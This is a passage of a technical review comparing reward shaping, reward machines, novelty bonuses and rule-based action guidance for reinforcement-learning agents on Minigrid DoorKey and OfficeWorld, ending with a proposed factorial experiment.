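On the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, the wide variation among first drafts came mostly from the code rather than from luck in training. Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five training seeds. Differences between the functions accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation, with a 95 per cent interval of 66 to 100. Training for 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000 left average success with first drafts practically unchanged, at 57.9 per cent. On KeyCorridor, where the functions explained an estimated half of the variation, longer training raised average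 success from 31.2 to 54.8 per cent.

### How much of the gain came from diagnosis

The rise from 2.3 to 97.6 per cent shows that a good reward can make the difference between failure and success within 3,000 episodes. It is much weaker evidence that diagnosing a bad reward is the best way to get a good one, because the model also received a general list of common faults when it revised its code, which it did not have when writing the first draft.

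Wang and colleagues tried to separate these influences. Revised code reached 68.6 per cent on the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor when the revision was based only on the numerical results and a request for something better. Adding the general list, but no warnings about the particular function, raised these figures to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. The full procedure scored higher, but with ten seeds the remaining differences could be due to chance.

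In a stricter test, the model saw the list of faults and a complete description of the interface before writing its first draft. The test included two more models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Model | DoorKey 8 × 8: first draft | DoorKey 8 × 8: revised | KeyCorridor: first draft | KeyCorridor: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
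| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Opus 5's gain of 15.7 points on KeyCorridor came from four of the ten seeds, and the other six were ties. DeepSeek's first drafts for DoorKey left almost no room for improvement.

Searching among drafts worked about as well as diagnosing one. In the Haiku set-up with the better prompt, the researchers generated two drafts, selected the better one after trial runs, had the model write two revisions using only the numerical results, and kept the best function. The search used no more model calls or training episodes than the diagnostic method was allowed. It reached 98.4 per cent on DoorKey and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 per cent for diagnosis, though these differences could also be due to chance.

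The diagnosis was sometimes wrong. Simulated running tasks have no point at which the agent succeeds, so the program recorded a success rate of zero. It compared this with average rewards of around 2,000 and warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the model removed useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents with revised rewards ended with an average return of 525, while agents trained for the same 1,600 episodes on the ordinary reward reached 882.

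### Novelty bonuses of the wrong size

A novelty bonus needs no knowledge of keys, doors or action numbers, so it avoids the faults in the language model's code. But the designer still has to choose a coefficient that sets its size relative to the task's reward. Wang and colleagues tried three coefficients for random network distillation on DoorKey, with ten seeds each:

| Grid | No bonus | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
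|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

With the smallest coefficient, the agent solved the 5 × 5 grid, but it also did so without the bonus. On the 8 × 8 grid, where an agent needs help, no coefficient worked. Adding the bonus to the language model's first drafts lowered their success on that grid from 58.3 to 0.1 per cent.

One likely reason is that reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving bonuses. With γ = 0.99, a bonus that averages 0.01 per step is worth up to 1 point if it continues, as much as the goal. The bonus from random network distillation shrinks as its predictor learns, but a training run of 3,000 episodes may end before the bonus has faded. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their result does not show what would happen with coefficients below 0.01 or longer training.

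### When a novelty bonus helps an agent with memory

Reward structure, meaning which behaviour is rewarded, can determine whether novelty is useful. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tested this with E3B and NovelD, two bonuses that reward novelty within each episode. Each agent used PPO with one of five kinds of memory network or none, and each combination was run with ten seeds.

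In MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid on an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can learn the path within an episode. Without a bonus, the agents with memory succeeded in only 14 to 20 per cent of tests. The E3B bonus brought the agents more experience, but only some could retain what they needed from it. It raised the success rate of one network, RetNet, from 16 to 56 per cent, but that of an older type, GRU, only from 14 to 18. An agent with no memory fell from 6 per cent to nearly zero.

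Another Minigrid task needed much less memory. The agent had to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching side at a junction, where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. It could see only 3 × 3 cells, so it first had to find the object. With E3B, GRU's success rate rose from 50 to 92 per cent, and that of LSTM, another older network, rose from 50 to 98. In a third task, the environment showed ten symbols on a fixed schedule and the agent had to repeat them in reverse. There was nothing to explore, and neither bonus had a substantial effect.

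These agents trained on the grid tasks for 20 million steps, at least ten times as long as the DoorKey agents of Wang and colleagues. The researchers also chose the bonus coefficient, 0.03, in a preliminary search. The agents' gains therefore do not contradict the failure of random network distillation on the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid.

### Small payments that stop exploration

The same experiments changed the MysteryPath reward in ways meant to leave the best policy the same. One version charged 1/128 of a point for every wrong step. Another paid 0.1/128 for re-entering a known cell. A third version paid 0.1 for progress along the path, which directly rewards the agent for remembering it. The table gives success rates for two of the networks:

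| Change to the reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 18% | 16% | 56% |
| Charge for wrong steps | 0% | 17% | 0% | 55% |
| Payment for known cells | 3% | 18% | 7% | 55% |
| Payment for progress | 31% | 18% | 75% | 61% |

The penalty for wrong steps stopped every network from learning the task. An agent has to make mistakes to discover an invisible path, but even 20 mistakes subtract only 0.16 points, while success adds 1. Exploring is therefore still worthwhile for an agent that can use what it finds, but an untrained agent can't do that yet and experiences only the penalties. The agents learned to stay on cells they knew to be safe until the episode ended.

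The reward for known cells can add at most 0.1 points over an episode of 128 steps, yet it also cut success to a few per cent. Even when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged (policy invariance), or nearly so, it can ruin learning for 20 million steps by stopping the agent from gathering the data it needs.

Both novelty bonuses undid the damage. NovelD's bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents needed a push to start exploring rather than a bonus that fully offset the penalty. But if 0.3 is an average over all steps, the bonus may have been larger than the penalty on the steps that matter, because NovelD gives it only on first visits.

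E3B lowered success when the task already rewarded progress, because the bonus it gives at every step competed with that useful reward. NovelD did less harm in this case and raised the success rate of one network, GatedDeltaNet, from 67 to 82 per cent. A novelty bonus is therefore most useful when the task's reward gives no guidance or discourages exploration, and may do harm when that reward already guides the agent well.

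### When the labels are wrong

A reward machine that gives reward only for finishing the task leaves the agent no extra rewards to pursue instead. But it relies on its labelling function to report events correctly, and when an event is rare, many of the detections from even a very accurate sensor can be false. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor in OfficeWorld that is right 99 per cent of the time, both when there is coffee and when there is none.

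Coffee lies on 2 of the 108 cells. In 10,000 visits spread evenly over the grid, the agent is on a coffee cell about 185 times, and the sensor reports 183 of them. It also raises about 98 false alarms on the other 9,815 visits, so only 183 of its 281 reports, or 65 per cent, are true. A machine that treats every report as true would often move to the stage "has coffee" when the agent has none, and the agent would then set off for the office without coffee.

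Parac and colleagues tested ISA, an earlier program that learns reward machines and treats every sensor report as correct. It did well on three OfficeWorld tasks with perfect sensors. When only 90 or 80 per cent of reports from the affected sensors were correct, its performance dropped sharply, and on the task of visiting A, B, C and D it never converged to a good policy.

Their own program, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each stage instead of choosing one. After a coffee report from the 99 per cent sensor, for example, the agent acts on a 65 per cent chance that it has coffee. To learn the reward machine, the program uses the sensor probabilities to draw ten possible versions of each episode's events. It then looks for a machine that fits the likely versions, with a penalty for each version the machine doesn't explain. Because some versions can be left unexplained, the program doesn't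 have to add stages to account for sensor errors.

When only the sensors for the first items were noisy, Prob-IRM solved the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task at every noise level, about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine. On the four-letter task, it succeeded at 90 per cent sensor accuracy but did worse at 80 per cent, mainly because of one difficult set of maps.

Longer tasks are harder because each step adds another chance of error. In a separate test at 80 per cent accuracy, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. If each event has an 80 per cent chance of being reported correctly, all the reports are correct in 51 per cent of three-step successes and 33 per cent of five-step ones, so the program has fewer error-free examples to learn a longer task from.

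Even on the short coffee task, agents with more realistic sensors ended with suboptimal policies, whether they used a learned reward machine or the correct one. For the sensors, Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect events. On a scale where 1 means no missed events or false alarms, the classifiers averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations.

In one test, the correct machine did worse than a learned one. The coffee, office and decoration sensors were noisy, and false reports of coffee and then of the office gradually raised the estimated probability that the task was complete. The program ends an episode once the estimated probability that the machine has reached a final state is at least 50 per cent, so some episodes stopped too early. This probability happened to rise more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that describes the task perfectly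 may be a poor choice if its sensors are unreliable.

Repeated sensor reports from the same place cause another error, because they raise the estimated probability without adding information. If an agent gets a report of coffee and then bumps into a wall twice, getting the same report each time, its estimated probability of having coffee rises from 65 to 88 and then 96 per cent. In principle, an agent could earn shaping rewards this way by standing still, but Parac and colleagues saw little effect in practice. They note that an earlier method corrects the problem with a recurrent network but needs perfect labels during training.

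A simpler remedy is to accept a report only if its probability exceeds a threshold. At 80 per cent accuracy, a threshold of 0.7 worked, but with a threshold of 0.9 the program rejected every report and learned nothing. A designer who knows the noise level can choose a suitable threshold, but tracking a probability for each stage makes a threshold unnecessary.

Learned reward machines can also leave out a necessary step. If the agent could reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, a program looking for the shortest reward machine would learn "reach the office" and omit the coffee, because that would fit every recorded success. DoorKey has this structure, since the agent can't reach the goal without the key. Its shortest reward machine would therefore have a single stage, which is correct but doesn't help the agent search.

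### Reward machines written by foundation models

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, write the whole reward machine. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o for most tasks, received a description and a picture of the task. It produced the stages, the rewards, code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticised the result over several rounds, and a person could intervene. During training, the agent received the current instruction, encoded as numbers, along with its usual observation.

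On DoorKey, DQN agents with these machines outperformed plain DQN and DQN with a curiosity bonus at every grid size tested, on both fixed and random layouts. They also solved three harder Minigrid tasks, UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, with near-perfect reward, while the other agents made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, PPO agents with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while plain PPO made almost no progress. Each result comes from only three seeds, but the difference between solving a task and making no progress is large.

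Every method that Wang and colleagues had tried on BlockedUnlockPickup had a success rate below 1 per cent, and they concluded that reward shaping alone could not solve the task. Their experiment and the ARM-FM experiment used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. The agents also saw different information. In the earlier study, the language model's functions kept a record of which bonuses they had already given, but the agent could not see it, whereas an ARM-FM agent sees its current stage. We cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered most.

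An experiment with up to ten tasks at once, in a related grid world, gives some evidence that the machine's instructions and rewards both matter. Agents that received only the instructions soon failed as the number of tasks grew. Those that received only the rewards learned something but struggled. Agents that received both kept a high success rate on all ten tasks.

Creus Castanver and colleagues list the corrections that people made to the generated machines. DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup and the Minecraft-like task needed none. Three other machines or groups of machines had faults:

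| Task | Fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| UnlockPickup | The machine ignored the possibility of dropping the key | A person asked for a transition back to the earlier stage |
| KeyCorridor | The rewards were too sparse | A person suggested rewarding progress such as entering new rooms |
| Meta-World robot tasks | The robot grasped the object but did not move it to the target | A person changed the size of the rewards |

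In the corrected UnlockPickup machine, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for getting the key and -0.1 for losing it, so it gains almost nothing by repeatedly getting and losing the key.

The labelling code can be wrong even when the reward machine is correct. The researchers had several open models write machines and labelling code for 1,000 grid tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code. These scores measure only whether the code looked right to the judging model, and no agent trained on most of the tasks.

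Creus Castanver and colleagues also offer a rule for checking a reward machine before training. No loop through its stages may earn a positive total, and the final reward must exceed everything the agent can earn without finishing. They argue that the best policy for the machine is then also best for the original task. The rule catches most rewards that an agent could collect endlessly, but it does not rule out detours. In the earlier example with two coffee machines, a one-time bonus of 0.8 for coffee satisfies both conditions, since delivery earns 1, but it still makes the slower route the better one.

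## Where the views part: results on DoorKey and OfficeWorld

A mistaken reward does lasting harm because the agent learns to collect it. A designer can avoid this by leaving the rewards unchanged and using prior knowledge to guide the agent's actions. Veronese and colleagues took this approach and compared it with a reward machine on DoorKey and OfficeWorld. They concluded that adding rewards is inefficient.

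### Rules that suggest actions

Their method, SR-DQN, combines DQN with symbolic reasoning, which here means a few logical rules that suggest actions. Earlier programs by other researchers had learned these rules on easier tasks. The three rules for DoorKey come from a 5 × 5 grid with one key:

- Pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door and the agent is carrying nothing.
- Open a door if it is locked and the agent is carrying the matching key.
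- Go to the goal if the door is unlocked.

Under the rules for OfficeWorld's coffee task, the agent should go to the coffee if it has none and to the office if it has some, unless the next step would break a decoration. "Go to" is not an action the agent can take, so further rules translate it into one. For example, a target on the left suggests the action "left" (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026, *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

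At each step, SR-DQN works out which actions the rules suggest and gives every action a weight w. A suggested action gets the weight ρ and any other action gets 1 − ρ, where ρ is the designer's confidence in the rules. Veronese and colleagues set ρ to 0.8. The weights affect both kinds of choice a DQN agent makes:

1. When it explores, with probability ε, SR-DQN picks actions in proportion to their weights instead of with equal chances.
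2. Otherwise, it multiplies each Q-value by 1 + ε·w before taking the action with the highest one.

Suppose a DoorKey agent with empty hands is facing the right key. Picking it up is the only suggested action out of five, so it gets a weight of 0.8 and the other four get 0.2 each, for a total of 1.6. When the agent explores, it picks up the key with probability 0.8/1.6, or 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for DQN.

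Now suppose the network wrongly prefers stepping forward, with a Q-value of 0.60 against 0.50 for picking up the key. At ε = 0.5, SR-DQN compares 0.50 × 1.4 = 0.70 with 0.60 × 1.1 = 0.66 and picks up the key anyway. The table shows how this changes as ε falls:

| ε | Pick up, rescaled | Forward, rescaled | Chance of pick-up, SR-DQN | Chance of pick-up, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 50% | 20% |
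| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 15% | 6% |

The rules influence which experience the agent collects, but the network still learns from the task's own reward. A wrong rule can therefore waste steps, but it can't add a bonus for the agent to collect repeatedly.

However, multiplying Q-values has no effect on values of zero and lowers negative ones. If an untrained network gives −0.10 for picking up the key and −0.11 for stepping forward, the rescaled values at ε = 0.5 are −0.14 and −0.12, so the suggestion makes stepping forward, the wrong action, score higher. No true Q-value in these tasks is negative, but early estimates can be. Before the first success, reliable help must therefore come from the weighted exploration.

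### How far the influence fades

In SR-DQN, ε falls linearly from 1 to a final value, and the influence of the rules falls with it. In OfficeWorld, ε reaches 0.05 after the first 10 per cent of training episodes. In DoorKey, it reaches 0.3 after 30 per cent and stays there, so the rules keep some influence throughout training.

At ε = 0.3, the agent chooses a suggested action if its Q-value is at least 1.06/1.24, or 85 per cent, of the best alternative's. With γ = 0.99, taking 15 extra steps lowers a Q-value by only 14 per cent. The agent therefore follows the rules even when an accurate network ranks another action higher, unless following them would add more than about 15 steps. At OfficeWorld's final ε of 0.05, the limit is about three steps.

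SR-DQN's training returns on DoorKey come from a network and a set of rules acting together, while the methods it was compared with used only a network. Almost a third of actions are still exploratory at that stage, and the rules improve those too. Testing the trained agents with the rules switched off would show how much the network had learned.

### The comparison

Veronese and colleagues trained DQN, DQN with a reward machine, and SR-DQN, each with five random seeds. They tuned DQN on easier tasks (coffee only, A then B, and DoorKey with one key) and kept those settings for the harder ones to see which method handles them without new tuning.

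| Task | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld, coffee and mail | 250,000 | SR-DQN ended highest. The reward-machine agent learned more slowly, to a lower and more variable return |
| OfficeWorld, A then B then C | 250,000 | The same |
| DoorKey 8 × 8, one key | 3 million | All three similar |
| DoorKey 8 × 8, two or four keys | 5 million | SR-DQN earned more than twice DQN's return and clearly beat the reward machine |
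| DoorKey 16 × 16, one or two keys | 10 million | Only SR-DQN reached an acceptable return |
| DoorKey 16 × 16, four keys | – | All did similarly badly |

The rules cost little computing time. They added between 30 seconds and 8 minutes to each run, which is at most 5 per cent.

Further tests on the 8 × 8 grid with four keys examined the parts of SR-DQN separately. Rescaling the Q-values alone did almost as well as the full method. Weighted exploration alone gave a smaller improvement, but its return rose faster at the very beginning, which fits with rescaling being weak before the first success. Lower final values of ε made the results much worse, and very high ones made the policies unstable.

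The confidence ρ also had to be moderate. At ρ = 0.5 every action has the same weight, so SR-DQN chooses exactly as DQN does, and below 0.5 it avoids the suggested actions. With ρ close to 1, the agent rarely tries actions the rules don't suggest, and rules from a 5 × 5 grid with one key are not accurate enough to be followed that closely.

### What the reward-machine agent was given

The full paper and its later version describe the OfficeWorld result as "proving the inefficiency of reward augmentation". The three-page summary by Veronese and colleagues in the AAMAS proceedings reports the same result without that phrase. The stronger claim depends on which kind of reward-machine agent they tested.

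Veronese and colleagues don't say whether their DQN agent reused each step for every stage of the task. They say only that they combined DQN with reward machines as designed in the 2018 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues. That paper's method, QRM, does reuse steps, but the description of the new agent covers only its rewards. If the agent did not reuse steps, it lacked the feature that helped most in earlier OfficeWorld tests. This would matter much less on DoorKey, where reuse can help little.

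The form of the added reward is also unclear. Veronese and colleagues tried different rewards for the machine's transitions and kept those that worked best on the easier tasks, which sounds like fixed bonuses rather than potential-based shaping. This tuning may not have separated useful bonuses from useless ones, since every method learned the task on the 8 × 8 grid with one key.

The two agents did not have equal information. In OfficeWorld, SR-DQN's rules use the known positions of the coffee and the office, so if the coffee is ten steps away, SR-DQN receives a suggested direction at each step. The other agent gets no guidance from its transition reward until it reaches the coffee.

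On the harder DoorKey maps, which have extra keys, the rules suggest picking up only the key that matches the door. This helps a lot because the agents had no action for dropping a key. In standard Minigrid an agent can carry only one object, so an agent that picks up the wrong key can no longer finish the episode. With four keys, choosing at random fails three times out of four.

Veronese and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues, who invented HuRL, as theoretical support. But that theory implies only that shaping *need not* speed up learning, and HuRL itself puts prior knowledge into the reward. Like ordinary shaping, SR-DQN keeps the full discount factor, so the theory gives no reason to expect its network to learn faster. Its advantage more likely comes from better exploration and from the decisions that the rules determine.

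### The same rules with PPO

Murari and colleagues, who include two of the SR-DQN researchers, ran a more informative comparison using PPO. Their reward-machine agent received a small bonus or penalty for each action, depending on whether the rules suggested it, and further rewards for advancing through the machine's stages. The rules could therefore influence it at every step, as they do in SR-DQN. PPO cannot reuse steps, and in OfficeWorld all the agents could see whether they had the coffee and which rooms they had visited, so the experiment compares added rewards with action guidance without differences in memory or reuse.

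H-PPO-Product and H-PPO-SymLoss both use rules to suggest actions to a PPO agent. H-PPO-Product multiplies the probability of each suggested action by up to 2 and then renormalises. If PPO gives five actions equal probabilities, a single suggested action rises from 20 to at most 33 per cent. H-PPO-SymLoss adds a term to the training objective that pulls the policy towards the suggestions, without directly changing the action probabilities. Both effects shrink to zero during training, so the final policies do not rely on the rules as SR-DQN's do.

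On DoorKey, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible return on the 16 × 16 grid with four keys, after 100 million steps. The reward-machine agent learned the 8 × 8 grid with one key, though its results varied more. With four keys, its return stayed at zero throughout training, below plain PPO, so the added rewards did harm here.

The bonus for suggested actions may explain this. As written, the rule about keys applies whenever there is a matching key and door and the agent is carrying nothing, even if the key is across the room. The agent could then earn the bonus on every step by trying to pick up a key it cannot reach. Even a bonus of 0.01 per step could add up to as much as the reward for reaching the goal. Murari and colleagues do not give the size of the bonus or test this explanation, and the agent's success with one key shows that any such loophole did not always prevent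 it from learning the task.

On OfficeWorld's two easier tasks, the reward-machine agent and plain PPO were close behind H-PPO-Product. On the coffee-and-mail task, H-PPO-Product learned fastest at first but levelled off at a return slightly above 0.65, while H-PPO-SymLoss ended highest. H-PPO-Product may have levelled off because the rules cover only the coffee and send an agent with coffee to the office even if it has no mail. In a water-world task with two colour sequences, plain PPO did worse than the agent with added rewards but better than H-PPO-SymLoss.

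Guidance can also enter between the reward and the action. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, add it to PPO's advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected:

new advantage = η·A + ξ·U

Here A is the usual advantage and U measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches useful examples, some of them from a language model. If A is 0.01, U is 0.4, η is 1 and ξ is 0.5, the new advantage is 0.21. Once ξ has fallen to 0.01, the new advantage is only 0.014. The rewards stay the same, so U never enters the value estimates and earlier actions get no credit for leading to a high U. Nourzad and Joe-Wong report that this method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and matched methods that consult a language model much more often.

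### OfficeWorld across studies

The 2026 results look like a reversal of earlier ones, in which reward machines and automated shaping sped up learning. The studies tested different things, however. In *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*, a 2025 paper on reward machines, for example, both agents used QRM, and only one also had knowledge about cause and effect. In a small office world with two doors, this knowledge let the agent learn never to open one of them, and it reached the best policy sooner. The table sets this result beside the others:

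| Study | Learner | Tasks | Added reward | Starting Q-values | Runs and steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2020 | Table, with or without reuse | Four tasks together; coffee and mail | None, or potential −v* | 2 | 60 runs | Reuse helped, and so did the potential |
| Camacho and colleagues, 2019 | Table, with reuse | Standard tasks | Potential −v* | Not given | 30 runs | Faster with the potential |
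| *Expediting Reinforcement Learning* | QRM | Leaving by the right exit | None; causal knowledge instead | – | 20 runs | Faster with the knowledge |
| Parac and colleagues, 2026 | PPO with a machine | Coffee | Potential, higher near the goal | Network | – | Similar final return with and without shaping |
| Veronese and colleagues | DQN | Coffee and mail; A, B, C | Tuned rewards for transitions | Network | 5 runs, 250,000 steps | Slower, with a lower return |
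| Murari and colleagues | PPO | Four tasks, trained separately | Bonuses for actions and transitions | Network | 1 to 25 million steps | Close to plain PPO on easy tasks, below the best method on hard ones |

The clear gains from added reward all come from agents that stored Q-values in a table. In the largest of those tests, the potential may have helped mainly by lowering starting values that were far too high, a problem that newly initialized networks don't usually have. The other main source of gains was reuse, which PPO cannot do and the DQN agent may have lacked. The new results are therefore compatible with the old ones, and they add evidence that rewards for transitions do little for deep networks in OfficeWorld, at least at the sizes tested.

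The number of training steps may also matter. Murari and colleagues gave PPO 25 million steps for the coffee-and-mail task, a hundred times as many as DQN had. A DQN agent that is still learning after 250,000 steps may catch up later, so a low return at that point is stronger evidence of slow learning than of a bad final policy.

### DoorKey across studies

On DoorKey, even agents without any help give contradictory results. The table lists them with the kinds of help that each study added:

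| Study | Learner and map | Help tested | Budget | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | PPO and DQN, 8 × 8, one fixed layout | None | 5 million steps | – | Solved after 835,000 and 723,000 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO, 8 × 8 | Generated reward code | 3,000 episodes | 10 | 2.3% success without help, 97.6% with revised code |
| Murari and colleagues | PPO, 8 × 8, one key | Added rewards; action guidance | 5 million steps | – | All learned quickly |
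| Veronese and colleagues | DQN, random 8 × 8 maps, one key | Added rewards; action guidance | 3 million steps | 5 | All similar |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | DQN, several sizes, fixed and random | Reward machine with instructions | – | 3 | Better than plain DQN at every size |
| *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* | DQN, 8 × 8 | Subgoal rewards | 1,000 learning steps | – | Score of 0.0 |

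The shortest experiment is the easiest to explain because 1,000 learning steps is very little training for a DQN agent. DQN scored 0, even though subgoal rewards were apparently counted. Some reported scores are above 1, which is impossible with the ordinary DoorKey reward alone. A variant that used a softmax, which turns Q-values into action probabilities, scored 0.74. When training is this short, how an agent chooses its actions can matter more than which rewards are available.

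In the longer experiments, plain agents may fail at 2 million steps and succeed at 3 or 5 million because their progress is uneven. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports that when agents learn DoorKey from stored steps, the differences between predicted and observed values before the first success come mostly from errors in the network's estimates. Replaying the steps with the largest differences then mainly repeats noise. Once successes are frequent enough to learn from, performance can rise quickly, so a modestly larger step budget can take an agent from near-zero to near-perfect success.

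Learning also depends on how the algorithm uses successes after the first one. If Wang and colleagues' plain PPO agents succeeded in 2.3 per cent of episodes throughout training, each had about 70 successes in 3,000 episodes. PPO discards each batch after a few updates, so each success contributes to only those updates. DQN stores successes and can train on them many times, which may help explain why plain DQN solved the same grid.

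The available actions also affect the search. Minigrid's full set has seven actions, including "drop", whereas both Verona papers use five, without "drop". An agent that chooses randomly from all seven actions drops the key about once every seven steps, unless something is in the way, so it rarely carries the key as far as the door. With the five actions, an agent that picks up the key keeps it for the rest of the episode. If Wang and colleagues kept the full set, their untrained agents faced a much harder search on the same map.

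Two other differences favour plain agents in some studies. Murari and colleagues tuned PPO on exactly the 8 × 8 grid with one key. Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed layout, so an agent can memorise one route instead of learning to look for keys.

The two studies that gave DQN a reward machine also got different results. Creus Castanver and colleagues found that it helped at every grid size. Veronese and colleagues found that it made no difference with one key on the 8 × 8 grid and did not produce an acceptable return on the 16 × 16 grid. The agent in the first study also received written instructions, which may account for part of the difference, since the rewards worked much less well without them in a related grid world.

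*Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a continuous version of DoorKey. The agent moves smoothly instead of from cell to cell, needs hundreds of steps, and gets a reward only at the goal. A planner finds the shortest route on a simplified grid map. One agent received a shaping potential equal to the negative of the remaining route length, another received the next subgoal on the route as an input, and a third received both. Each result is an average of five runs.

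In the main DoorKey test, the agent with only the potential came close to the one with both kinds of help, and the agent with only subgoals eventually succeeded too. On larger grids the gap widened. The agent with both stayed almost perfect up to 10 × 10, while the success rates of the other two fell quickly. (The agent with only subgoals used a different method, LTL2Action, so this isn't a perfect comparison.)

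These results are evidence against a general verdict on whether added reward helps. The potential guided the agent in the right direction throughout the task, much as SR-DQN's rules do, and with this guidance, reward shaping worked well on moderate grids. On large grids, the agent also needed to see what to do next.

### A factorial test of memory, reuse, reward and guidance

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could separate the effects that these studies mix. DQN is the natural choice of algorithm because it can reuse steps. The experiment needs three factors:

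| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Stage of the task | Hidden; visible; visible, with each step reused for all stages |
| Added reward | None; a one-time bonus for each stage; a potential |
| Action guidance | None; SR-DQN's weights and rescaling |

These factors give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The first factor covers both memory and reuse, since an agent cannot use experience from other stages if it does not know which stage it is in. The agents' ordinary observations must not reveal the stage, because then it would not be hidden in the "hidden" setting.

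The potential and the action guidance should contain the same knowledge. Researchers could derive both from d, the number of steps left to complete the task from each position and stage. Action guidance would suggest the actions that reduce d. With a goal reward of 1, the potential would be γᵈ⁻¹, the true value of each state, which favours the same actions. The optimal shaped Q-values would then be close to a new network's estimates, so starting values should not put the potential at a disadvantage. Many shaped Q-values would be negative, so SR-DQN's rescaling would need a small change, such as adding the potential back before multiplying.

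The most useful test tasks would be coffee and mail in OfficeWorld, where reuse should help, and the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid with four keys, where it should help little. Each combination needs the same amount of tuning on the task itself, including tuning of its exploration schedule. The final tests should switch off both exploration and the rules.

If action guidance still beats the potential when both contain the same knowledge, Veronese and colleagues are right that this knowledge shouldn't go in the reward. If the two do equally well, SR-DQN's original advantage came from the additional knowledge it was given. A large gain from reuse in OfficeWorld would suggest that the reward-machine agent there lacked its most important feature. Adding two conditions with HuRL's reward and lower discount factor would show whether the long horizon was the obstacle.

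Five seeds per combination would be too few. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of 0.19 with five seeds each and 0.08 with 30. In a factorial design, every run also helps estimate the effect of every factor. With 30 seeds per combination, the overall effect of action guidance would be estimated from 270 runs with it and 270 without, for a standard error of about 0.03.

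Veronese and colleagues report that a DQN run in OfficeWorld takes 40 minutes. At that rate, the 540 runs would take about 360 hours of computing, plus time for the extra updates for reuse. On DoorKey, at 2 hours and 10 minutes per run, they would take about 1,170 hours.
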